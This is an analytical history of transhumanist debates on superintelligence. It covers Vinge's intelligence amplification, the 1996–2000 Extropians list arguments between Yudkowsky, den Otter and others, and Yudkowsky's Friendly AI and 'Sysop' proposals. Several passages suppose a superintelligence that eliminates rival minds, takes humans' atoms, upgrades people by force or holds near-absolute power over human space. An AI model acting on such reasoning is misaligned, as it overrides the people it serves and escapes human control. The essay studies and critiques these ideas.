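If superhuman minds were coming anyway and nobody could rely on their kindness, one response was to make sure some of them started out as people. Vinge called this approach intelligence amplification, or IA, in contrast to AI. He counted every improvement in people's ability to find and share information as a small instance of it. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any existing written intelligence test.

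Vinge had been writing about the idea since the 1960s. More recalls in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* that Vinge's second published story, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), was about a brain connected directly to computerized data. The hero is the first experimental subject, a chimpanzee whom researchers have raised to human intelligence, so in this uplift story humans are the more capable species.

Vinge argued that IA was very likely an easier road than AI, because in humans the hardest development problems have already been solved. An engineer who builds on a working mind does not first have to find out what a mind is. He suggested several projects that computer scientists could begin at once:

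- **Chess teams.** Tournaments could admit teams made up of a human and a computer, to find out whether the pair could beat either alone. In his later notes Vinge found that Good had proposed such teams in 1965, and mentioned that the chess champion Garry Kasparov had since developed matches between computer-assisted players.
- **Decision support that works both ways.** Programs of the time tended to act as oracles. Vinge wanted the user to guide the program as much as the program informed the user.
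- **Networked groups.** A team on a local network could become more effective than its members, and he proposed thinking of it as a "combination organism". He warned against using such tools for political meetings, where they would simply enforce the power of whoever made the rules.

He thought the Internet was moving fastest of all and might bring on the singularity before anything else did.

Direct connections to the brain were harder. Vinge thought a link carrying 100 bits per second might be feasible, because the brain learns so flexibly that surgeons might not need to pick the target neurons precisely. Such a link would greatly help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus. (At eight bits a character, 100 bits per second is roughly 125 words a minute, about the pace of speech.) Tapping the optic nerve might allow about 1 megabit per second, ten thousand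 times as much, but would require detailed knowledge of how vision works and an enormous web of very precisely placed electrodes. It would also use a pathway the brain already has. Adding a new fast channel would be "vastly more intractable", and Vinge's only suggestion was to put the electrodes in place while the brain was still forming, which he proposed trying on animal embryos.

This weakens the claim that IA is easier. IA is easy as long as the computer stays outside the head, but there it does little to change the mind that uses it. The deeper version, with the computer inside the head, might work only for creatures that get it before birth. In that case, a living adult who hoped to become superhuman would be no better off than under Good's breeding scheme.

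### Why he could not call it safer

Vinge had hoped to find that IA was clearly safer than AI, since it lets humans take part in what comes next. After reviewing his proposals, he concluded only that they deserved consideration and might give people more options.

One of Vinge's informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". The first person to become much more intelligent than everyone else gains an advantage in getting the next improvement, and nothing obliges that person to share. Vinge also worried about what such people would be like, because millions of years of evolution have left humans inclined to treat competition as deadly. Much of that may be unnecessary in a modern society, where losers copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. But the inclination remains, and a mind built from scratch might be far more benign than an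 amplified human.

In a talk to a futurist conference, Vinge (2005) credited a version of the second worry to his friend Mike Gannis. Gannis liked to say that if humans were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only one person to go first, and then he would pat himself on the chest. Vinge agreed with everything except the choice of person. Nearly everyone feels the same way, which is a fair reason not to let anyone decide the matter alone.

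But the contrast between violent humans and gentle machines depends on who builds the machines and under what pressure. Vinge argued earlier in the same essay that competition would favor dangerous machines over safe ones. If so, competition among their makers could give machines much the same traits that competition among animals gave people. A designed mind would lack humanity's particular history, but its designers would still have to keep competition from shaping it in worse ways.

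By 2005 Vinge was somewhat more hopeful about intelligence amplification (IA). He most feared a hard takeoff, especially one at the end of an arms race, in which two countries take enormous risks in the last few hours. Amplified researchers might keep up with events as the runaway approached, which might not slow anything down but would allow some thought and control. He proposed two ways to lessen the danger Gannis had described. Nobody could ban secret military research on IA, so governments and others should encourage public research. And as many people as possible should benefit as the work went on, partly because humanity as a whole was already a greater-than-human source of wisdom. Both measures address the elite more directly than the baggage, since each amplified person would still carry just as much of it, though they could at least check one another.

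Vinge did not think intelligence amplification (IA) was the most likely route. He ranked it third in the bets he gave to Finney and colleagues, tied with a gentle merging of people and their technology into one large organism. He agreed that IA might develop slowly but thought it too might be explosive once it arrived.

### The dilemma of growth

Suppose all this went well, and people became superhuman safely and lived as long as they liked. Vinge thought they would still face a problem, which can be set out in steps:

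1. A person who lives indefinitely either keeps the same mental capacity or grows.
2. A mind that keeps the same capacity will, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person.
3. So anyone who wants to live indefinitely as a person has to keep growing.
4. A mind that has grown great enough may look back and find little fellow-feeling with the one it started as.
5. So a person who wants to live forever may end either as a recording or as the distant ancestor of somebody else.

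The second step is less certain than it sounds. A mind with a fixed number of parts has only a fixed number of possible states, so if it were cut off from the world and ran by strict rules, it would eventually repeat itself exactly. But a memory of just 300 bits has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms, so this argument doesn't show that a mind would repeat itself within a few thousand years. Vinge's figure is a guess about boredom and habit, which he supported with a science fiction story, Larry Niven's "The Ethics of Madness". In 1998 Vinge was more generous, and said he could imagine living a thousand or even ten thousand years, but that to live a million he would have to become "something greater".

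Anyone who took the easy route to superhumanity, thinking faster without growing, would reach the loop sooner. An uploaded person who thinks a million times faster than before would get through even the generous figure of three thousand years in about 26 hours of outside time.

In the fourth step, Vinge asked whether a mind that had grown great enough would still care about its original self. He granted that the later being would be everything the original was, and vastly more. His doubt also matters for people who stay unaltered, because he hoped their successors would remember their roots and treat them well. If a great enough mind loses its feeling even for its own earlier self, it seems unlikely to keep much for them.

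The argument does not depend on how fast a mind grows. Someone who grows in small, careful stages over ten thousand years ends up as far from the start as someone who gets there in an afternoon. Philosophers still dispute whether growing in stages keeps someone the same person. The argument also applies to humans in the care of benevolent gods. If the gods give them endless life but leave their minds alone, they become the tape loops, so Vinge has a better reason than ambition to want to become a god.

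Vinge did not conclude that people should refuse to become superhuman. "I don't object!" he wrote in 1998, though he added that the goal was not quite what it had once seemed. He told Wired that his dream in life was to be a whole lot smarter and live forever, but that anyone who tried to define those two things precisely might end up with something like many people's idea of Hell.

### The end of the familiar self

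The dilemma still assumes a single mind that lasts and can look back on its past, and Vinge did not expect even that to survive. Human minds stay separate partly because speech and writing carry so little between them. Strongly superhuman minds could communicate at whatever rate they liked, including rates far beyond speech. They could copy parts of themselves and merge with one another, and a self could grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. He thought this would make the new era deeply strange "no matter how cleverly and benignly it is brought to be".

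Vinge saw in this future some of humanity's happiest dreams, a place without end where people could truly know one another. He also thought it looked a lot like his worst case, in which human-like minds work inside larger ones. Both futures contain minds that are parts of other minds, but they differ in whether a part can leave and whether it had any say in joining.

In an essay for a 1996 science fiction convention, which he attached to his replies to critics, Vinge tried to show that such a world need not be cruel. One of his models was bacteria, which compete but also pass genetic material to one another, so the losers often contribute to later solutions. The other was the business corporation. Firms win and lose, merge and split, and very few of their employees die as a result. Similarly, a very large mind might form to work on a very complex problem and then break up into "smaller souls",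 perhaps of only human size.

The corporate comparison is reassuring because people who survive the end of a company have lives outside it, with their own bodies, homes and memories. That may not hold for merged minds. A mind that has merged completely with others has no separate life to return to, and the smaller souls that emerge may not match those that went in. Vinge accepted that this undermines the notion of a persistent self, which he called the bedrock of existence for most people. His consolation was that much of what people value need never be lost, and he listed knowledge, memory and thought, but not the person who has them.

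Vinge concluded that the new era was too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil, which assumes isolated, unchanging minds with limited communication between them. He saw the first signs of a replacement in Good's Meta-Golden Rule, and perhaps in rules for distinguishing self from other by how much information flows between them. But people who stayed unaltered would still be separate minds communicating in words. The old frame would fit them as well as it ever had, and they would have to hope that the beings around them still understood it.

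## Would a superintelligence raise humans up? The mailing-list debates of 1996–2000

In Vinge's account, people who stayed unaltered could only hope for the goodwill of greater minds. Members of the Extropians list argued over whether that hope was reasonable. They also debated the larger hope that a superintelligence might turn humans into its equals. They called a superintelligence a Power, a word from Vinge's fiction.

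In November 1996, Yudkowsky announced two new essays to the list and said that one of them, "Staring Into the Singularity", explained why it was futile to discuss life after the singularity (Yudkowsky, 1996). Two years later, he discussed it in detail in *Singularity Analysis*, offering "educated guesses" about what a superintelligence might do with existing humans (Yudkowsky, 1998).

### Three questions about motive

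Yudkowsky thought that only three questions about a superintelligence's motives mattered. Does it need atoms for anything, or does it have all the resources it wants? Does it consider humans valuable? If it does, would it upgrade them by force? The answers give five outcomes:

| Needs atoms? | Values humans? | Would use force? | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Makes no difference | They die |
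| Yes | Yes | Makes no difference | They become superintelligent or stay human forever, whichever is more efficient |
| No | Yes | Yes | They become superintelligent |
| No | Yes | No | They live as software in simulated worlds until they "grow up" |
| No | No | Makes no difference | They probably get all the computing capacity they want, or else keep their atoms and nobody bothers them |

(Yudkowsky did not mention atoms when he discussed force. The table assumes he meant cases where atoms are plentiful, since otherwise his rules would sometimes give two different answers.)

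People's wishes affect the outcome only if the superintelligence values humans, has resources to spare and refuses to use force. If it valued humans but was short of resources, it would decide whether they stayed human based on efficiency, and Yudkowsky added that perhaps only the "valuable" part of them would remain. Even in the kindest outcome, the phrase "grow up" implies that being human is a phase.

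The essay contains an argument that could give a superintelligence that valued people a reason to override them. Yudkowsky imagined skeptics who admit that they could reprogram themselves until their personalities were gone, but ask why they would want to. He agreed that they would refuse at their present intelligence, and that they could live safely without becoming more than human if the superintelligence allowed it. But he thought that even a slight increase in intelligence would weaken their reluctance until it was gone. He thought hope and fear would not survive in a mind that instantly knew the exact probability of every statement. Fear of change, which he considered the only reason not to redesign oneself completely, would disappear too.

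A superintelligence that believed this could expect everyone it upgraded by force to approve soon afterwards. But their approval would prove as little as the fading worries of Stiegler's heroine, since the upgrade itself would produce it. The prediction is also a problem for anyone who plans to take one small step and then decide about the next, since they would care less about stopping after each step. Yudkowsky gave little evidence for the prediction. People who know the exact odds of losing something they love can still dread losing it, so knowing the odds better need not end the attachment.

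He would not say which outcome he expected, writing that all three questions had excellent arguments on both sides and that the arguments changed every month. His thinking rested on a theory of motivation in which moral questions are questions of truth, and truths are more stable than lies as a mind grows. Any goals that evolution or programmers had put into a mind would therefore fade, and the correct goals would replace them. He gave an 85% chance that this became certain above some level of intelligence, at least for AIs that humans could design. He warned readers that trying to give an AI lasting goals of their choosing was "incredibly dangerous".

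Yudkowsky later gave up this theory. Its weak point is the assumption that goals are a kind of fact, since a mind could know everything about the world and still need something to determine which facts it cares about. If the theory were true, people could do little about a superintelligence's attitude to humans except wait and find out. Without the theory, that attitude depends on what the superintelligence's makers build, and they could try to build one that helps.

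### The Compact, the Archive, Synchronization and the Pause

The same essay lists sixteen ways in which humans and superintelligences might both continue to exist, or in which the singularity might leave the human world much as it is. Yudkowsky rated each for plausibility and gave his highest rating, "moderate probability", to only two. In one, superintelligences leave the universe for somewhere better. In the other, they conclude that all goals are worthless and become inactive. Four of the lower-rated scenarios involve augmentation.

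Yudkowsky gave a "low probability" to the Compact, an agreement under which superintelligences everywhere donate a quintillionth of their capacity to the species that created them. They keep to it because one young species in a quintillion can check how earlier superintelligences behaved before having a singularity of its own. This is an attempt at the selfish reason for kindness that Vinge had found so hard to state, but it is incomplete because Yudkowsky did not say what the watchers could do to a superintelligence that broke the agreement.

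The gift might also be too small. A quintillionth of the Sun's output is about 400 megawatts, but six billion human brains, at 20 watts each, use 120,000 megawatts. A superintelligence would have to spread well beyond the Solar System, or compute far more efficiently than a brain, before a quintillionth of its energy could support everyone.

Even so, the Compact is the only scenario on the list that guarantees people a free choice. They live as software until they are intelligent enough to join the singularity, or to commit suicide if life turns out to have no meaning. Yudkowsky could see no other way for superintelligences to offer help and also leave people alone. He thought they would either care about humanity and remake the world, or not care and ignore it. Three years later he published plans for a being that would offer people help and also leave them alone.

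The Archive, also "low probability", addresses Vinge's worry that a mind might outgrow itself. In this scenario, superintelligences upgrade people, and past a certain point nothing of the old personality is left. But if computing power is unlimited, the earlier selves can keep running as active programs, from the person who first met the singularity up to the most intelligent version that is still recognizably the same person. Millions of versions might go off and alter themselves while the original remained as a backup. Yudkowsky thought this would probably be the most fun for a human.

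The Archive lets one person both accept the upgrade and decline it, but the archived original does not experience what the later selves become. Someone who wanted to be a Power and found they were the copy who had stayed behind would have reason to be disappointed. The archived selves would also depend on whoever ran the computers. Yudkowsky suggested, as a plot twist for novelists, that the caretakers might suddenly leave and everyone else would fight over a disintegrating world.

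Yudkowsky called Synchronization "very slightly plausible" and gave Stiegler's story as his example of the result. In this scenario, all of humanity moves up at the same time and rate, and for at least a thousand years of subjective time nobody can create a seed AI, an AI that can improve itself into a superintelligence. He did not think the delay would happen naturally; elsewhere in the essay he guessed that an AI stuck at about human level would break through within ten years. People would have to arrange the delay, and he expected cheaters to break it.

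He did not explain how, but Yudkowsky described one route in June 1999. Once somebody can upload a single human, they need only run that human faster to have a singularity. A cheater who thought at twice the agreed speed would gain a year's lead every year and could spend it on becoming faster still. The plan fails if one person succeeds, and six billion people over a thousand years is a great many chances. If each person had only a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of cheating successfully, the expected number of successful cheaters would be

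6,000,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000,000 = 6.

The Pause, also "very slightly plausible", deals with cheating by putting one group in charge. That group develops advanced nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, so far ahead of everyone else that it controls the material world. It could then raise everyone's intelligence slowly and at the same pace. It could also confiscate dangerous technology and declare a thousand-year holiday in which nobody ages and nobody becomes a Power. Yudkowsky thought this would resist cheating slightly better in its early stages, but doubted that nanotechnology was easy enough to give anyone such control. The rulers would also be best placed to cheat, and nobody could stop them.

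### Den Otter's case against uplifting rivals

The next summer, a list member who signed himself den Otter argued for synchronization on a small scale. Den Otter (1999) had already said in March that a rational person would accept almost any sacrifice to delay the singularity until he himself could transcend. Lorrey objected that the first uploads would be expensive and that nobody would ever upload if nobody could allow anyone else to go first. Den Otter proposed that a group upload together. He wrote that November that he objected to anyone or anything having a head start.

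In July the argument moved to a thread called "IA vs. AI". Den Otter thought Yudkowsky's plan of building an AI and hoping it would be kind was nearly suicidal. Yudkowsky quoted his reasons at length, and they can be set out in steps:

1. Humans evolved altruism, honor and affection because they are weak and have to cooperate.
2. A superintelligence would not start with these feelings, or could remove them.
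3. It would have no need of other minds, which could compete with it for resources or threaten it.
4. Humans can become such minds, or build them.
5. So a rational superintelligence would not uplift humans, and would probably not keep them around either.

More found this puzzling. He wrote that by the same reasoning, people should keep their children ignorant, since educated children will grow up to compete with them. He thought den Otter was assuming a zero-sum world, in which one party can gain only what another loses. If Africa became as rich and educated as Europe and America, More would see a large addition to the world's ideas, goods and services, not a threat. He thought humans who became uploads would likewise give a superintelligence more partners for productive exchange.

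Den Otter replied that exchange is for the weak and limited. A superintelligence that ran into an obstacle could build itself more computing modules, and if it wanted company, it could create some or delete the wish. Peers would therefore offer it no benefit, and Den Otter counted their value as negative because they would use up resources and might have hostile goals.

More's examples all involve humans, who cannot copy their own skills at will and whose abilities overlap a great deal. Unlike a parent with a child, a superintelligence might be able to take the materials that make up a person and build something more useful, so the gains from trade that More described do not guarantee that it would prefer trading with people to replacing them.

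But den Otter's argument doesn't rule out uplift. A human with ten times Einstein's intelligence would be no rival to a mind a million times more capable still, so a superintelligence could uplift people a long way and stay safe, provided it kept its lead. Its need for security would only limit how far they rose. Den Otter also had to assume that helping people is worth nothing to a superintelligence, which is true only if it does not care about them for their own sake.

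Den Otter's own plan had a related difficulty. If rational superintelligences get rid of rivals, several people who became superintelligent together would try to get rid of one another. Den Otter thought they would more likely compromise, since nobody would have a head start. They would have to be kept equally capable, however, and he conceded that programs without minds of their own might manage this only up to a point, after which it would be "every upload for himself".

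But More and den Otter agreed on a good deal. More thought some superintelligences might want to harm humans, so it made sense to meet them from a position of strength, and he preferred augmenting people to building independent AIs. He said that, unlike Moravec, he had no interest in something better taking his place: "I want to *become* something better." Den Otter also had no use for mental offspring and wanted to experience the future himself.

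### Why the passage might need a Power to help

Yudkowsky first objected that the group plan would take too long. If progress continued at its current rate, he expected nanotechnology by 2015, AI beyond human level by 2020, the first uploads by 2040 and uploading for the average person by 2060. Den Otter would therefore have to prevent a war fought with nanotechnology for 45 years, stop anyone from building an AI for 40, and stop dictators from uploading themselves for 20.

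Den Otter answered that 25 years and 20 years would be enough, because his plan needed only the first few people to upload. Yudkowsky was counting the years until everyone could. Den Otter added that some of those few might choose to uplift the rest later, though on his own view of rational superintelligences they would have every reason not to.

Den Otter also questioned the 2040 date for uploading. Yudkowsky had said that nearly everything Drexler had written about would follow within a year of the first molecular assembler. If nanotechnology advanced everything else that fast, den Otter argued, uploading might not take another 25 years.

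Yudkowsky's other objection would apply even if the group had unlimited time. After moving their minds into a computer, its members would still have to upgrade them. He argued that evolution had not designed human minds to survive changes to their basic structure, and that such changes were very likely to drive people insane. He also argued that people could not upgrade themselves accurately enough to remain who they were. "A high-fidelity transition from human to Power requires a Power to help", he wrote, and until one existed, anybody who uploaded was a suicide volunteer.

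If he was right, the first Power would have to be an AI or a person badly changed by the process, because nobody would have been there to help a human upgrade faithfully. This also reverses den Otter's advice to go first. If the first Powers are kind, a person is safer waiting for their help, and if they are unkind, den Otter's group has to win a race that Yudkowsky thought it would almost certainly lose.

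Den Otter answered that researchers could upload animals first. If a dog, a dolphin and a monkey survived, he thought a human probably would too. Researchers could also leave the brain intact and switch consciousness back and forth between it and the machine. After uploading, a person could test different settings on copies of themselves running at very low speed, adopt the settings that worked well, and begin another round.

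Animal trials would test the transfer but reveal little about the upgrade, since nobody knows how a superintelligent monkey ought to turn out. The slow copies are a better idea because they would test the enlargements, which Moravec's operation did not do. Keeping each copy slow also gives the original time to stop it. But a less intelligent mind has to judge a more intelligent one, which might hide its faults or have faults too subtle for the original to recognize.

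The copies would also be people. Den Otter planned to merge with each one or terminate it, and suggested perhaps removing their free will surgically. Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind being killed. Den Otter's method makes the upgrade safer for the person who survives, but it does so by passing the danger to copies who remember being that person and may not agree to it.

Yudkowsky's claim that only a Power could help was a judgment about untried technology, and he admitted he could be wrong. He kept his doubts about augmentation even after changing his mind about motives. In January 2026, he met More and two other veterans, Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg, for another debate. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), he remained skeptical that augmenting human brains would be a safer path for people who cannot make powerful AI safe.

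### One percent against ten

Yudkowsky also expressed the choice in numbers, which another member, Paul Hughes, quoted in his reply. Yudkowsky put the chance that a person picked at random would be among the first six to upload at one in a billion, or six out of six billion. He gave den Otter himself an "extremely optimistic" 1% chance, and gave AIs an "extremely pessimistic" 10% chance of being benevolent. He concluded that concentrating on AI was ten times better. Hughes accepted the first two figures and asked what Yudkowsky really thought the third was, and Yudkowsky answered 50%.

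Den Otter asked why the group should have only six members when it could have 600 or 6,000. He thought few people outside the transhumanist movement would care to join, so those who did would each have a better than 1% chance. He estimated that a mass upload would give everyone a better than 10% chance of survival, and those taking part up to 50%. When he asked whether Yudkowsky would get into a machine that killed its user nine times out of ten, Yudkowsky replied that den Otter was offering him one that killed its user 99 times out of a hundred.

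The two percentages measure different things. The 10% is the chance that an AI is kind once it exists, while the 1% is the chance of getting into the first group of uploads. A fair comparison needs every step on each route:

- AI: (chance of building it before a catastrophe) × (chance that it is benevolent)
- Uploading: (chance that it comes before both AI and a catastrophe) × (chance of joining the group) × (chance that the group stays sane and keeps its agreement)

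In August, Yudkowsky supplied one of the missing numbers when he said that his chance of building an AI before nanotechnology arrived was falling into the 30s. At 35%, the AI route succeeds 3.5% of the time if AIs have a 10% chance of being benevolent, and 17.5% of the time if they have a 50% chance. Both figures are still higher than 1%, and the estimate for the uploading route also leaves out steps that would lower it. But both are far below the 50% chance that den Otter thought members of his group might have.

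So the calculation depends mainly on the order in which the technologies arrive. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that if uploading were going to come before AI, he would be a big fan of uploading and treat AI as a toy. He expected nanotechnological war first, then AI, then uploading, so he worked on AI, the earliest one he wanted. No such war had happened by 2015, when he expected the technology for it. Since then, AI has advanced much further than uploading, which supports his placing AI before uploading, the part of his ordering that mattered most for the comparison.

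He was less sure of the figure for benevolence. In July he called 10% "extremely pessimistic", but by 1 August his estimate was 10% on some days, 30% or 70% on others, and 50% if he split the difference. He had tried to infer what superintelligences want from the fact that nobody has seen any. Hungry ones should already have eaten the Earth, and helpful ones should have sent robots. Neither had happened, so he said he might as well flip a coin. He was honest about his ignorance, but not knowing which of two things will happen does not make them equally likely.

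Den Otter said only that the chance of a benevolent superintelligence should be "a lot lower than 50%", but he could have pressed this point harder. If he was right that no rational superintelligence tolerates rivals, that chance is close to zero, and even a 1% chance of uploading would be the better bet. The two men would have had to agree on whether rationality implies selfishness before they could usefully compare percentages.

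Yudkowsky held that selfishness is an evolved emotion, as arbitrary as honor, and that a rational mind would not put itself first without a reason. Den Otter replied that a mind needs some selfishness to survive and has to survive to do anything else. Yudkowsky rightly pointed out that this makes survival a means to other goals, not an end in itself. But a superintelligence that wanted survival only as a means could still be dangerous to anyone who got in its way.

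Yudkowsky also argued that if every mind becomes selfish as it grows, growth must change people so much that it hardly matters who the resulting Power used to be. Den Otter answered that he wanted continuity of consciousness, and that he had already changed enormously since he was two. In his view, someone else's Power would be of no use to him, even if it became identical to his own.

When Yudkowsky and den Otter resumed the argument in March 2000, Yudkowsky now put the odds at 30% for AI and 0.1% for uploading. He got the 0.1% by supposing that a thousand people upload and only one can win. He admitted that he had pulled the 30% "out of thin air". Den Otter replied that the true figure for AI could then be anything, even less than 0.1%.

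### An AI to oversee the upgrade

Meanwhile the two had found some common ground. Yudkowsky offered to upload den Otter's whole group, start them all at once and walk away, or to stay on as a judge without being upgraded himself. If they didn't trust him, he could write an AI to do the job. Den Otter answered in December 1999 that Yudkowsky could hide almost anything in the AI's code, but he called a specialized AI for human uploading an "elegant" compromise and offered to help.

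In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) developed this into a larger proposal. He reasoned that if superintelligent minds do not all arrive at the same goals, people might be able to build one that follows a lasting set of instructions "for lack of anything better to do". The instructions for this "Sysop Mind" would include giving every human the opportunity to upload and upgrade, and not letting anyone harm others. To enforce this ban on harm, it would have to stay more intelligent than everyone it upgraded, and those people would probably be able to act on the outside world only through it.

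In 1998 he had told readers never to try giving an AI lasting goals of this kind. The new proposal also answers den Otter's argument about rivals. A mind can want to survive, and even to remain superior, without wanting all the resources. If one of its goals is for humans to become all they can be, destroying them would defeat that goal.

But den Otter had objected to anyone having a head start, and the Sysop would have a permanent one. Yudkowsky granted that this might sound constricting but doubted that it would feel that way, because people could easily do anything that did not conflict with the Sysop's goals. That may be enough for someone who mainly wants to live longer and think better, but it is less attractive to someone who wants no one to have power over them.

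Yudkowsky argued that den Otter could not avoid such an arrangement anyway. He listed the points still in dispute, including whether a group of uploads, who could trust one another no more than they could trust an AI, would end up needing their own Sysop. Den Otter agreed that the list largely summed up their differences.

### Slow and fast singularities

Other members wanted to avoid both the race to upload and the all-powerful AI. In July 1999 Billy Brown advised den Otter to concentrate on connecting brains to computers. Den Otter quoted him as saying that this would increase intelligence long before uploading was possible and make the upload a gradual transition. By December den Otter had come to think that people might escape many of the risks of uploading together if they added hardware to their brains until the biological parts were redundant.

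Samantha Atkins made the fullest case for this path in September 2000, in a thread called "Why would AI want to be friendly?". Eugene Leitl had argued there that an advanced AI would have no reason to be friendly. Leitl (2000) wrote that the gap in complexity between it and a human would probably be larger than the gap between a human and a virus, and that researchers do not think about ethics when they study a virus. Atkins (2000) proposed starting with humans instead and augmenting them continuously and voluntarily, first with external devices and later with internal ones. She thought this was the best way to keep humans "in the loop" and to end up with something reasonably likely to care about them.

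Leitl agreed that it would work in principle but raised four objections:

- It is slow.
- It is technically demanding, because implants have to be compatible with living tissue and would probably require nanotechnology.
- It is ethically difficult and dangerous, since it involves brain surgery.
- It joins two very different kinds of system, and so requires a very good understanding of the brain.

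The slow pace of augmentation worried him most. He expected computers to be powerful enough within 20 to 30 years for people to breed an AI by artificial evolution, and augmentation to have made hardly any progress by then. The AI would improve itself so quickly that people with implants would fall as far behind as people without them.

Atkins replied that people were already gradually augmenting themselves. Many expected office workers to be online almost continuously by 2009, and devices then carried in a bag or pocket would move closer to the body. She thought AI was at least as hard to build as implants, and that humans might have to become smarter before they could build it at all. In that case, AI could not arrive until augmentation was well advanced.

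A quarter of a century later, both have been partly right. People do carry devices connected to the internet, but surgeons still put implants into brains to treat illness and disability, not to make healthy people more intelligent. Meanwhile, AI has advanced a great deal without augmented researchers.

Atkins also doubted that slow neurons would hold an augmented person back as much as Leitl thought. She imagined someone directing several software agents that ran at full speed, and supplying the judgment they lacked. Slow judgment, she said, was much better than none. But she was describing the period before human-level AI, and Leitl was worried about what would happen afterwards, when the agents would have judgment of their own.

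Other members asked whether a slow singularity was possible. Lorrey (2000) used "fast" to mean, in effect, a hard takeoff that either an AI or an upload could start. In a slow singularity, people add capabilities to their minds over a long period before any such takeoff, until their original bodies can die without their noticing. He thought the slow version was more likely. Emlyn (2000) thought a slow singularity contradicted the definition of a singularity, because exponential growth "doesn't really have a slow option".

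Exponential growth can be slow. If something doubles every twenty years, a person has most of a working life to adjust to two doublings. Emlyn may have meant that any steady doubling eventually becomes too fast to follow. That is true, but Lorrey's slow singularity happens largely before that point, and people whose own abilities were also doubling could follow for longer.

Atkins did not claim to know whether the singularity would be fast or slow. She advised people to proceed as if it would be slow, because that might give them a little more control for a little longer, which "could literally make the difference between life and death for billions". This is good advice if preparing for a slow singularity does no harm in a fast one. Yudkowsky would have said it does harm, since he thought every year spent on anything slower than AI was another year in which nanotechnology might destroy the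 world.

Leitl also had little faith in the superintelligence's goodwill if augmentation came too late. He told Atkins that an AI could gain nothing from dealing with humans except the atoms in their bodies. Atkins answered that, if so, everyone should work to make sure nobody ever built one.

Leitl did not think a permanent ban could last. He suggested that people should not build AIs by artificial evolution until uploading was mature. They should slow the transition down, bring as many people as possible up to a higher level, and only then let it go at full speed. He stressed that this *might* work. His plan was a version of Synchronization, with a temporary ban on one kind of AI instead of a thousand-year delay, and a single cheater who bred an AI early could still defeat it. Leitl also mentioned those who would not come along, whom he called "Amish & Co" and counted among the endangered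 species. He hoped that some of those who had gone ahead would look after them, and expected them to die out otherwise.

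## Plans for a benevolent superintelligence that helps people grow, 2001–2004

The mailing-list debates were mostly about whether a superintelligence would be kind to people. From 2001, some of the same writers supposed that its makers could build a kind one, and asked what it should do for each person. This was also a hard question, because a kind being with almost unlimited power could give people what they ask for or what they would ask for if they understood more, and the two can be very different.

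To see how the plans differ, suppose a woman asks the superintelligence for ten times her present intelligence by tomorrow. She is a sane adult and nobody is pressing her, but the change would be sudden. Her request is also vague, because there is no agreed scale for measuring "ten times" as much intelligence. She might want her present mind to run ten times faster, which would make her weakly superhuman in Vinge's sense, or she might want a better kind of mind. The superintelligence has to work out what she means before deciding whether to do it.

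### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length work for the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky (2001) argued almost the opposite of his 1998 theory that a mind finds the correct goals as it grows. He held that an AI has only the goals that something in its history put there, so it will not become kind by getting smarter if nobody has made it kind. When people worried that an AI would prefer its own goals to humanity's, he asked where those goals would come from.

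By his own account, Yudkowsky had spent a year or two relying entirely on the possibility of an objective morality, meaning moral truths that a mind could prove without assuming any others. He did so because he accepted a rule that no effect can be more valid than its cause. Human values come from evolution, which has no moral authority, so by this rule they have none either. But the rule is itself a human intuition, so it invalidates itself too. He concluded that some values could be worth acting on even if no objective morality exists.

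He still thought an objective morality might exist and wanted the AI to be able to recognize it. In the meantime, he thought its makers should give it starting values and the ability to correct them, including any mistakes the makers had made. He now believed a superhuman AI without friendly goals would probably end humanity, so he could no longer leave the superintelligence to discover how it should treat people and had to suggest an answer himself.

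### The transition guide and the Sysop

Yudkowsky thought a single AI would most likely improve itself to superintelligence within weeks or hours and develop advanced nanotechnology. It would then have the potential for nearly absolute physical power and would choose how much of it to use. He hoped this AI would be what he called a transition guide, which would develop nanotechnology and later technologies safely, find out what existence after the singularity was like, and help humanity reach it. In 1999 he had said that people would need a helper to become Powers without losing themselves, and the transition guide would also fill that role.

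Many people would be afraid to give anything that much power. Yudkowsky replied that humans abuse power because evolution rewarded ancestors who did, and that an AI would have no such tendency unless somebody put it there. He also distinguished having physical power from using it to order people about. A being that could do anything but never acted would, in practice, be absent. But power can do harm without corrupting whoever holds it, because a guide that sincerely wanted to help people but misunderstood what they wanted would do more damage the more powerful it was.

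The guide might build a Sysop or turn itself into one. Yudkowsky had suggested a "Sysop Mind" to den Otter in 2000, and now he described it more fully. Just as a computer's operating system stops one program from overwriting another's memory, the Sysop would guard all the matter in human space so that nobody could kill, hurt or alter another person without that person's explicit permission. Yudkowsky described it as something between a friendly genie and a law of physics. People could do as they liked with the matter they owned, but an attempt to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbor's house would fail.

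He explained why everyone might need the same Sysop by criticizing Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which uploaded people live in many separate communities. If attack is easier than defense, one aggressive superintelligence can destroy everyone who lacks protection. Yudkowsky compared each new superintelligence to a card from a deck that contains the ace of spades. If each had a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance that a hundred in a row were peaceful would be

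0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%,

and for five hundred it would be below 1%. If defense is easier, a cruel ruler could create trillions of victims behind walls that no rescuer could break.

A Sysop would prevent both disasters, but creating one is also a gamble. Gambling only once makes catastrophe less likely, but if the gamble fails, nobody has anywhere to go. Yudkowsky knew the objection that humanity shouldn't stake everything on one system. He treated it as a factual claim that might be true, in which case a friendly AI would choose many independent civilizations instead. He thought the programmers should leave this decision to the AI rather than make it in advance.

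### Asking for an upgrade, or for nothing

Once the Sysop existed, it would sweep the Earth with microscopic machines and let everyone choose whether to upload and receive a six-billionth share of the Solar System, stay on Earth, or stay for now and think about it. Yudkowsky set no deadline for the third option, so nobody would have to make the single irrevocable decision that Moravec's law required of people leaving Earth. He told people who feared that only the rich would take part that nobody would have to pay, because a superintelligence with nanotechnology has no use for money.

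People who wanted an upgrade would ask the Sysop, which would grant any request that broke no rule, including one to become superintelligent. For instance, they could not use more than their share of resources or have someone else upgraded against that person's will.

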